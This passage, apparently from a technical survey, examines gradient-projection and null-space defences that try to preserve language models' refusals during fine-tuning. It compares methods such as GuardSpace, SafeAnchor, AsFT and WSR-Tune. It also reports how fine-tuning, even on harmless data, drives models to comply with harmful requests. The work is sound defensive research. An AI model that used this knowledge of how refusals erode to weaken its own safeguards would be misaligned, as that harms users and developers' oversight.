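Projecting twice removed the leak but did more damage than projecting only the gradient. Chavan and colleagues attribute the extra damage to Adam's running averages, which contained only projected gradients and so gave the step the wrong scale. This fits the derivation for small remainders, where Adam divides by a small number and enlarges the step because its averages include only what projection leaves.

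The leak was much smaller in GOAL, where Chen and colleagues found that 3.6% to 4.7% of a projected gradient's length returned to the protected directions after Adam's scaling, in two Llama-2 models and a Gemma model. GOAL protects few dimensions, so Adam's uneven scaling moves little of the gradient into them, whereas Chavan and colleagues leave so few directions free that almost any disturbance lands in a protected one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Chen and colleagues measured individual gradients at the end of training, with no weight shrinkage, rather than the total change in weights.

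Ma and colleagues found a case where projecting before Adam worked far better. They trained Mistral-7B to label sentiment with code letters and tested whether it still gave 23 answers it had previously got right. Their constraint was one-sided, so it removed only the part of an update that would raise the loss on old examples. It used either one average gradient for the old examples or a separate gradient for each category.

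| Constraint | Old answers kept, projection before Adam | Old answers kept, projection after Adam |
|---|---|---|
| One average gradient | 97.8% | 7.1% |
| One gradient per category | 96.7% | 70.7% |

Without any constraint, the model kept 5.4%. These figures are averages over eight runs. Projecting before Adam also did better on two further sets of 60 questions each.

Leakage can't explain this result, because the updates that Ma and colleagues projected after Adam satisfied the constraint. But projecting against one average gradient blocks only one direction among millions, and Adam's step can still damage old answers in all the others. The gap also doesn't appear in single steps. When Ma and colleagues tried both orders from the same model state, with one average gradient, the loss on separate old examples changed by −0.012 with projection before Adam and −0.015 with projection after it,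 with wide margins of error. The gap probably builds up over training, when the order also affects Adam's running averages.

The two studies differ greatly in how much their methods protect. Projecting last gives an exact guarantee only for the chosen directions, so it is useful when they cover most of what matters but can't make up for choosing too few.

### Running out of free directions

A seven-joint arm with a six-dimensional task always has at least one free direction, because J has only six rows. A layer may have none, because enough recorded inputs can span its whole input space, so practical methods count directions with small singular values as free.

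A small singular value of J₂N₁ means that the robot's command may become very large, whereas a small singular value of a layer's recorded inputs means that those inputs have little strength in the corresponding direction, so an update along it does little harm.

Pham and colleagues show that if every singular value in the free subspace is at most c, the output for a recorded input changes by at most c times the norm of the trained matrix V. With c = 1 and a norm of 0.1, the output can change by up to 0.1, and doubling V doubles the limit. An approximate null space therefore brings back the dependence on step size that an exact one avoids. They keep V small with weight decay, which pulls it towards zero during training.

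The cut-off also determines how much the model can still learn. Hu and Zhou protect the main directions until their singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, and always leave at least one direction free. Nguyen and colleagues cap the protected directions at half the total.

Such limits matter because continual learning keeps adding protected directions. If each task needs 400 new ones, a layer with 4,096 inputs has 96 free directions left after ten tasks. A robot's hierarchy normally doesn't grow like this, because the controller can drop a finished task. A safety defence with one fixed set of prompts also avoids the problem, but a developer who adds prompts after each new attack will gradually use up the free directions.

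*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) gives some evidence that near-strict projection costs accuracy. It compares Adam-NSCL with a method that looks for a null space shared by the old and current tasks, and that also trains the network to imitate its earlier outputs. The figures are average accuracies over all tasks at the end of training:

| Image benchmark | Adam-NSCL | Gain from the shared null space method | Reduction in forgetting |
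|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 75.0% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 75.6% | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 59.1% | 0.7 points | 2.6 points |

The new method improved both learning and memory, so Adam-NSCL had not reached the best available trade-off between them, though part of the gain may come from the imitation.

### Letting part of the step through

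Pham and colleagues describe three methods that relax the projector instead of moving the cut-off. Scaled gradient projection (SGP) allows smaller updates along the directions that matter for old tasks. TRGP, a trust-region method, selects the old tasks most relevant to the new one and scales the projections of their weights. CODE-CL replaces the projector with a conceptor, a matrix that removes a different share of the update in each direction.

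For a direction with singular value s, a conceptor lets through the share λ²/(s² + λ²), where λ is a constant. With λ = 0.1, it compares with a sharp cut-off at 0.1 as follows:

| Singular value | Share let through by a sharp cut-off | Share let through by a conceptor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% |

This is the same formula as for a damped projector in a robot. Flacco and De Luca warn against damping the projector because it lets lower-priority tasks disturb the top one. In continual learning, this interference is deliberate because it gives the new task more freedom to change the weights. It also makes the priority soft, because a fixed share of every task gradient passes through the projector.

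*Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) relaxes the constraint after training by averaging the weights of a network trained with null-space projection and those of one trained for the new task. At the tenth task, the projected network counts for nine tenths of the average. The averaged weights can lie outside the null space, so the method compromises between the two networks rather than enforcing a strict ordering.

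Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, report that projection methods often struggle with complex networks. One relaxed variant, which changes old knowledge when the old and new gradients agree, was significantly less accurate than methods that reserve separate weights for each task.

Large language models seem to have more room. When Chavan and colleagues protect 99% of the directions on both sides of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, only a block of 41 by 41 remains free, or 1,681 numbers out of nearly 17 million. (Matrices that aren't square leave more.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine, and then tested its earlier abilities in reasoning, general knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions. The averages were:

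| Method | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| OPLoRA, original settings | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| OPLoRA, 99% protected | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Final step projected, 99% protected | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| The same, with directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

OPLoRA's original settings protect only the strongest 16 to 128 directions. Protecting 99% instead preserved ten more points of earlier ability without reducing performance on the new task. Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for most methods, so tuning each one separately could change the gaps between them.

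Their other experiments show that protecting too many directions can hinder learning. On the finance task, accuracy rose as they protected more directions and fell only at 99%. Protecting 99% left an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, too little freedom to learn a science task, so they had to reduce the protection to 90%. Model size also matters. In longer training on science with 99% protected, Qwen3-1.7B lost 8 points of earlier ability, while the 8B and 14B versions each lost 0.9.

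Recomputing the protected directions is another form of relaxation. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that finds the least-used directions of the current weights before each task, trains only within them, and merges the result into the model. Chavan and colleagues also recompute the directions during a task. A robot recomputes its projector too, but it keeps protecting the same quantity, such as the position of its hand. Recomputing directions from the current weights changes what the projector protects, so a direction that was protected at the start can later become available for training. In the Qwen3-8B tests, recomputing raised performance on the new task by 3.8 points and lowered performance on earlier abilities by 4.7 points.

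## Does the protection last through a whole training run?

A projector that is right for the first training step can be wrong for the hundredth. Suppose a model has two weights, and its safety depends only on their distance from the origin, which should stay at 1, so the safe settings form a circle. Training starts at (1, 0) and takes 100 steps of length 0.1 along a tangent, always turning the same way.

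| Method | Distance from the centre after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep using the first tangent | 10.05 |
| Recompute the tangent before each step | 1.41 |
| Recompute it, and also correct half of the current error at each step | 1.01 |

The first tangent points straight up, so following it for the whole run takes the weights to (1, 10). If the tangent is recomputed at each step, every step is perpendicular to the current radius. By Pythagoras, each step of length 0.1 then adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the center, which rises from 1 to 2 over 100 steps. The last method adds feedback to correct this drift, as a robot controller does to correct the position of the robot's hand.

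Smaller steps help only if the tangent is kept up to date. With 1,000 steps of 0.01, recomputing the tangent gives a distance of 1.05, while keeping the first tangent still gives 10.05.

GuardSpace and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) each compute their projector once, on the original model. A fixed projector exactly preserves one linear layer's outputs on the recorded inputs, because the weight changes that leave those outputs unchanged form a linear subspace. But a model's replies to other prompts depend nonlinearly on its weights, so the set of safe weights can be curved.

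### A fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning drifts into unsafe territory even if it sets out in a harmless direction. They model training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assume three things about the starting model:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Only a few directions in weight space affect safety strongly. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for safe replies. Moving a distance s along one of them costs at least ½λs², where λ is a measure of curvature.
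- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The constant γ measures how strongly.

A model with two weights, a and s, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be ½s² and the fine-tuning loss −a − 0.1as, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient flow gives

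ȧ = 1 + 0.1s and ṡ = 0.1a

At the start, s doesn't move. But a grows roughly in proportion to t, so s grows roughly as 0.05t² and the safety loss roughly as 0.00125t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Halfway through a run, only about 6% of the final safety loss has occurred, which is how Springer and colleagues explain safety failures that look sudden.

If we remove the s component from every step, ṡ is always zero, so s stays at zero however long training lasts and however strong the coupling is. The drift theorem covers only ordinary gradient flow that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions. It doesn't apply to GuardSpace, which keeps projecting during training. The abstract of the paper that presents the theorem, though, lists null-space projection among defences that "address only the initial snapshot" of the problem.

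If every step avoids a fixed subspace, the total displacement within that subspace is zero. Failure must then come from a subspace that has changed since the projector was built or was poorly estimated to begin with. Springer and colleagues say that projections have to track the changing subspace. In their appendix, they let the Fisher matrix vary, put an upper limit on how fast the sensitive directions can rotate, and show that the drift survives this rotation if the coupling is strong enough. But the path they analyze there is ordinary gradient flow, and an upper limit on rotation can't show that a projected run must fail.

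The circle shows how a projected run can fail, and it is also a counterexample to the law as stated. Let the safety loss be half the squared difference between the distance from the centre and the circle's radius, and let the fine-tuning loss fall steadily with the angle travelled. Gradient flow then follows the circle. All three conditions hold at the start, because only the radial direction affects safety, the first gradient is perpendicular to it, and the path bends towards the centre. The law predicts damage of at least about t⁴/8, but the safety loss stays at zero because the safe region bends with the path.

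If a projector removes the original radial direction from every step, the weights move along the first tangent, and the safety loss initially grows as t⁴/8. In this example, the strict projection itself causes the damage, since ordinary training causes none.

This counterexample is derived here and doesn't appear in the paper, but the paper's proof has a gap where the counterexample applies. The proof subtracts an error term of order t³ from damage of order t⁴, and for small t the error term is larger. At t = 0.1, with both coefficients equal to 1, the error term is 0.001 and the damage is 0.0001, so the lower bound is negative. The appendix's version rules out the circle by requiring the coupling to outweigh the rotation, but the main law has no such requirement.

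### Harm after training on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by training all the weights and once with LoRA. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Five of the datasets gave these scores:

| Training data | Llama: LoRA, all weights | Qwen: LoRA, all weights |
|---|---|---|
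| None | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10, 1.77 | 2.07, 2.15 |
| 100 school maths problems | 1.10, 1.38 | 3.63, 3.42 |
| 100 ordinary instructions, chosen because they weaken safety | 1.18, 3.70 | 3.15, 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71, 3.82 | 3.94, 3.78 |
| Openly harmful replies | 4.89, 4.51 | 4.55, 3.98 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama left the score practically unchanged.

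Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, which measures how far training moved the weights along the original model's sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that did more harm. The exception was the set of 100 chosen instructions, which scored about the same as harmless data.

Under LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm. One proposed explanation is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. If so, this matters for projection defences too, since many of them use LoRA and estimate their subspace on the original model. Computing the score also requires the finished weight change, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first.

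These experiments compare models only at the end of training and don't include a projection defence, so they don't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time or whether projection wears off.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights of Qwen3-8B step by step through fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions. It finds that small movements towards a "danger" direction add up while safety declines. This training also didn't use a projector.

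### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

A projection defence needs the safety directions to be few, so that the model has room to learn. It restricts learning less if other abilities don't depend on the same directions. If the defence computes its projector only once, the directions also must not change during training. Each of these three properties needs its own evidence.

The evidence that there are few directions is fairly good. In Springer and colleagues' models, the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix fall steeply. Some of that drop is automatic, because the matrix was built from the gradients of 100 safe replies and so has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with science questions, using the same method and 100 examples of each. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature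 for refusals and 27% for science.

The directions do not seem to be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference in each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, this part should have affected harmfulness much more than ability.

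For Qwen2.5-3B, trained on maths with a fifth of the data harmful, the results were as follows. Harmfulness again runs from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| A random half of the directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| The main half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| All of it | 73% | 1.99 |

The alignment directions were more powerful than random ones for both purposes. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect. Removing the directions from an update reduced harm and ability together. The updates from training on maths and on harmful data also overlapped more with each other than either did with the reverse of the alignment update.

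Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, start from the same difference in weights, which they call the alignment direction, but appear to reach the opposite view. They found that models stayed safe when moved much further along this direction than along a harmful direction, obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. The distance was 13 times as great in Llama-2, 44 times in Qwen-2 and 67 times in Gemma-2. Because the harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, AsFT penalises all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction.

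This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so a harmful direction would be too. Finding one harmful perpendicular direction doesn't show that the others are harmful.

Yang and colleagues also tried both penalties and found that restricting perpendicular movement made the model safer, while restricting movement along the alignment direction did not. But if the alignment direction is a single vector, the first penalty restricts nearly all movement and the second almost none, so simply limiting the size of the update would give the same pattern. A narrower variant estimated harmful directions from harmful data and steered training away from them. On news classification with a tenth of the data harmful, unsafe replies averaged 14.8% without a defence, 9.0% with the narrower variant and 3.2% with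 the full penalty.

A method that slows all changes to a model should also slow task learning. Yang and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy in most of their tests. Kim and colleagues also saw no loss on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Gemma-2-9B they measured maths accuracy of 36.6% with AsFT and 69.8% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

AsFT keeps updates along its safety direction, whereas GuardSpace keeps them out of its safety subspace. The two methods can still be compatible because they define safety directions differently. If the safe weights are pictured as the floor of a valley, the alignment direction is the route that safety training took along the floor, and the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix point up the walls. An update can then follow the route without climbing the walls, though the floor may have many more dimensions than the one AsFT leaves free. The route is safe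 only for a limited distance, since following it all the way back restores the base model.

| Method or study | How it defines the safety directions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Springer; Guo, Chen | Weight changes that most affect safe replies | A few directions dominate |
| AsFT | Aligned weights minus base weights | Movement along this line is safer than harmful movement |
| Ponkshe | Main directions of that difference in each matrix | They strengthen useful and harmful learning alike |
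| GuardSpace, WSR-Tune | Main directions of the inputs that safety data produce | Protecting them preserves refusals in tests |

Ponkshe and colleagues' result therefore doesn't directly refute GuardSpace, which projects the input side of each matrix and uses recorded activations instead of weight differences. Their separate test on activations comes closer to refuting it, because harmful and maths prompts shared more directions than chance would predict, and sometimes more than two sets of harmful prompts shared with each other. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, treats a separable safety subspace as something to test for in each model instead of assuming it exists.

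### What breaks when a model stops refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmless instructions. A version of Llama that had extra safety training on 10,000 examples complied with none of the harmful test requests before this fine-tuning and 59.6% of them after it.

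They then measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each part of the network. In one part of the last layer, it rose 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions, so the geometry of safety changes quickly during training. But sharpness measures how strongly the most sensitive direction affects the output, not where that direction points. A projector blocks a direction completely whatever its strength, so the rise alone wouldn't make a fixed projector outdated. The rise would matter if directions too weak to be included at the start became strong later.

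Guo, Chen and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance signals. But the last layer's output almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the gap wherever the damage had occurred. The result is therefore not proof that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies, although they treat it as such.

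The evidence from repair is stronger. Training on 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the extra-safe Llama's compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. That fixed phrase doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so much of the model's knowledge of harm must have survived.

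Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama models on 100 instructions whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples, and the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Gradient conflict could still be a cause, because they ranked the examples before training, and gradients change as the weights change. SafeGrad instead checks for conflict at every training step.

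Their longer runs come closest to testing whether the protection lasts. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the extra-safe Llama complied with. ASAM is an optimiser that moves the weights toward flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes have little effect.

| Method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| All weights, with ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
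| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

These runs took about 16 and 780 steps with LoRA. On the standard Llama model, the rate under LoRA rose from 2.4% to 44.8%. Restricting updates to a low rank delays the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. This is unsurprising, since LoRA limits how many directions an update can use without ruling out the harmful ones.

### Keeping the projector up to date

The direct way to fix an outdated subspace is to estimate it again. OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, does this for the general abilities it protects. Between estimates, the subspace lags behind the model, so the paper claims protection except for errors caused by this lag and by noise in the gradients.

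SafeAnchor applies the idea to safety. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tune a model on medicine, then law, then programming. For each domain, the method works as follows:

1. It estimates the safety directions from the Fisher matrix of 500 safety examples.
2. It removes those directions from the task gradient, though only partly in layers where the Fisher matrix is small.
3. It adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the safety examples.
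4. After the domain, it tests refusals on 200 other harmful prompts. If the rate is more than 5% below the original model's, it trains on safety examples for 200 steps, and for another 200 if necessary.
5. It estimates the safety directions again and merges them with the old ones.

The safety score below averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. Task accuracy is the average over the three domains.

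| Method | Llama-2-7B: safety, task accuracy | Mistral-7B: safety, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4, 38.2 | 88.7, 40.5 |
| LoRA | 43.6, 62.7 | 39.2, 65.3 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4, 59.2 | 63.8, 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor, Llama only | 85.2, 61.4 | – |

On Mistral, SafeAnchor's safety score was 82.6. The repair in step 4 ran after only 3 of 15 domains, so the projection and the penalty were usually enough to preserve safety without it. The comparison with SafeGrad doesn't isolate the value of re-estimation, because SafeGrad also recomputes its safety gradient during training and the two methods differ in several other ways.

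SafeAnchor's refresh is also slow. Each domain takes about 940 steps, and the projector stays fixed throughout. OGPSA refreshes every 5 or 30 steps.

Refreshing the protected subspace can't replace feedback, because it doesn't correct losses that have already occurred. On the circle, the recomputed tangent preserves whatever distance the weights have reached, even if that is already 1.41. Likewise, a subspace estimated from a model that has lost some of its refusals protects only the ones that remain. SafeAnchor's penalty has the same weakness because it compares the model with its state after the previous domain, so small losses can add up across domains. The refusal test can catch this build-up because it compares the model with the original.

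Merging old and new subspaces can also leave too few directions free for learning the task. After a quarter turn round the circle, the old radial direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1), so protecting both leaves no direction free. SafeAnchor limits the size of the merged subspace to avoid this, but may discard old directions that still matter.

Feedback also has to measure the right thing, and a small drift in a model's internal representations does not show that the model is still safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which describes a different defence from SafeAnchor despite the similar name, reports a test in which a model was trained on harmful examples under a tight constraint that kept its representations close to the original. The model regained harmful abilities, even though its representations moved less than they do in ordinary harmless fine-tuning. SafeAnchor avoids this problem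 by testing actual refusals, at least for the kinds of prompt its test includes.

### Weighting directions by curvature

Springer and colleagues call for defences that also limit the curvature that bends training towards sensitive directions. They think this currently takes too much computation, because the matrix ∇g, which describes how the fine-tuning gradient g changes with every weight, is enormous. But checking their coupling condition requires only the product of that matrix with g. A program can estimate this product from two gradients, one at the current weights and one a small step away along g, so a rough check during training should be practical.

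*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a "curvature-aware" method for protecting guard models, which screen the requests sent to other AI systems. The method finds 32 safety directions in the activations of several layers and penalises movement along them. The directions stay fixed, but every 50 steps the method updates how much each one counts towards the penalty. It also raises the whole penalty when the task and safety gradients conflict.

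The weights in this penalty are average squared activations, which measure how much the model uses a direction, not how sharply the loss curves along it. The penalty also responds slowly to conflict. Each adjustment can raise it by at most 2.5%, and adjustments happen only once every 20 steps, so it can rise by at most about a quarter over a run of about 190 optimiser steps.

The penalty made a large difference for one model, IBM's Granite Guardian, though the test used only 20 harmful prompts. The model refused 17 of them (85%) before training on 2,000 harmless instructions and none afterward. When the penalty was used during training, it still refused 15 (75%).

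Ordinary fine-tuning cut refusals by WildGuard, another guard model, from 35% to 5%, although the measured separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues infer that the damage occurred in the step that turns the representation into a decision, which resembles the routing explanation. If so, monitoring or protecting only the representation would have missed the damage.

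### Changing the coordinates

WSR-Tune, the method from Kim and colleagues, tries to separate safety from the task more cleanly instead of following a moving subspace. It multiplies each weight matrix W by a rotation U built from the inputs that safety examples produce:

W̃ = WU

It then freezes the entries of W̃ that matter most for refusals and trains the others. Freezing one entry of W̃ fixes a combination of entries in W. Because each entry of W̃ is either frozen or free, Adam's rescaling can't change the frozen ones.

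Kim and colleagues checked how selective this is by taking examples not used to build the rotation and measuring the share of the inputs' squared size that fell in the frozen directions.

| Coordinates | Safety examples | Maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 32% | 29% |
| Rotated weights | 53% | 36% |

The rotation makes the protection more specific to safety, but the frozen directions still carry more than a third of the maths inputs. Kim and colleagues say that the rotation does not completely separate safety from task learning, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the two overlap.

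On Llama-2-7B, the rotation had reduced failures to refuse with little loss of accuracy. The results for five other models, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on maths, were:

| Model | Failures to refuse: ordinary, WSR-Tune | Maths accuracy: ordinary, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0%, 1.4% | 45.9%, 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7%, 6.4% | 21.5%, 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3%, 5.6% | 12.1%, 13.7% |
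| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6%, 2.7% | 67.3%, 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4%, 5.0% | 69.8%, 70.8% |

The benefit is small where ordinary fine-tuning did little damage. On Llama-2-7B, the failure rate was 6.8% with 1% of the coefficients frozen and 6.9% with 10% frozen, so a small part of the rotated matrix seems to provide most of the protection. Building the rotation took under 10 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for training.

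WSR-Tune computes the rotation and the set of frozen coefficients once, with no later updates or feedback, so in principle it has the same weakness as the first tangent. Its results suggest that the safe region doesn't curve much over three passes through a maths dataset, but they don't cover a longer run or a series of domains like SafeAnchor's. One could measure how soon fixed coordinates become outdated by running WSR-Tune on such a series, with and without a new rotation for each domain, and testing refusals along the way.
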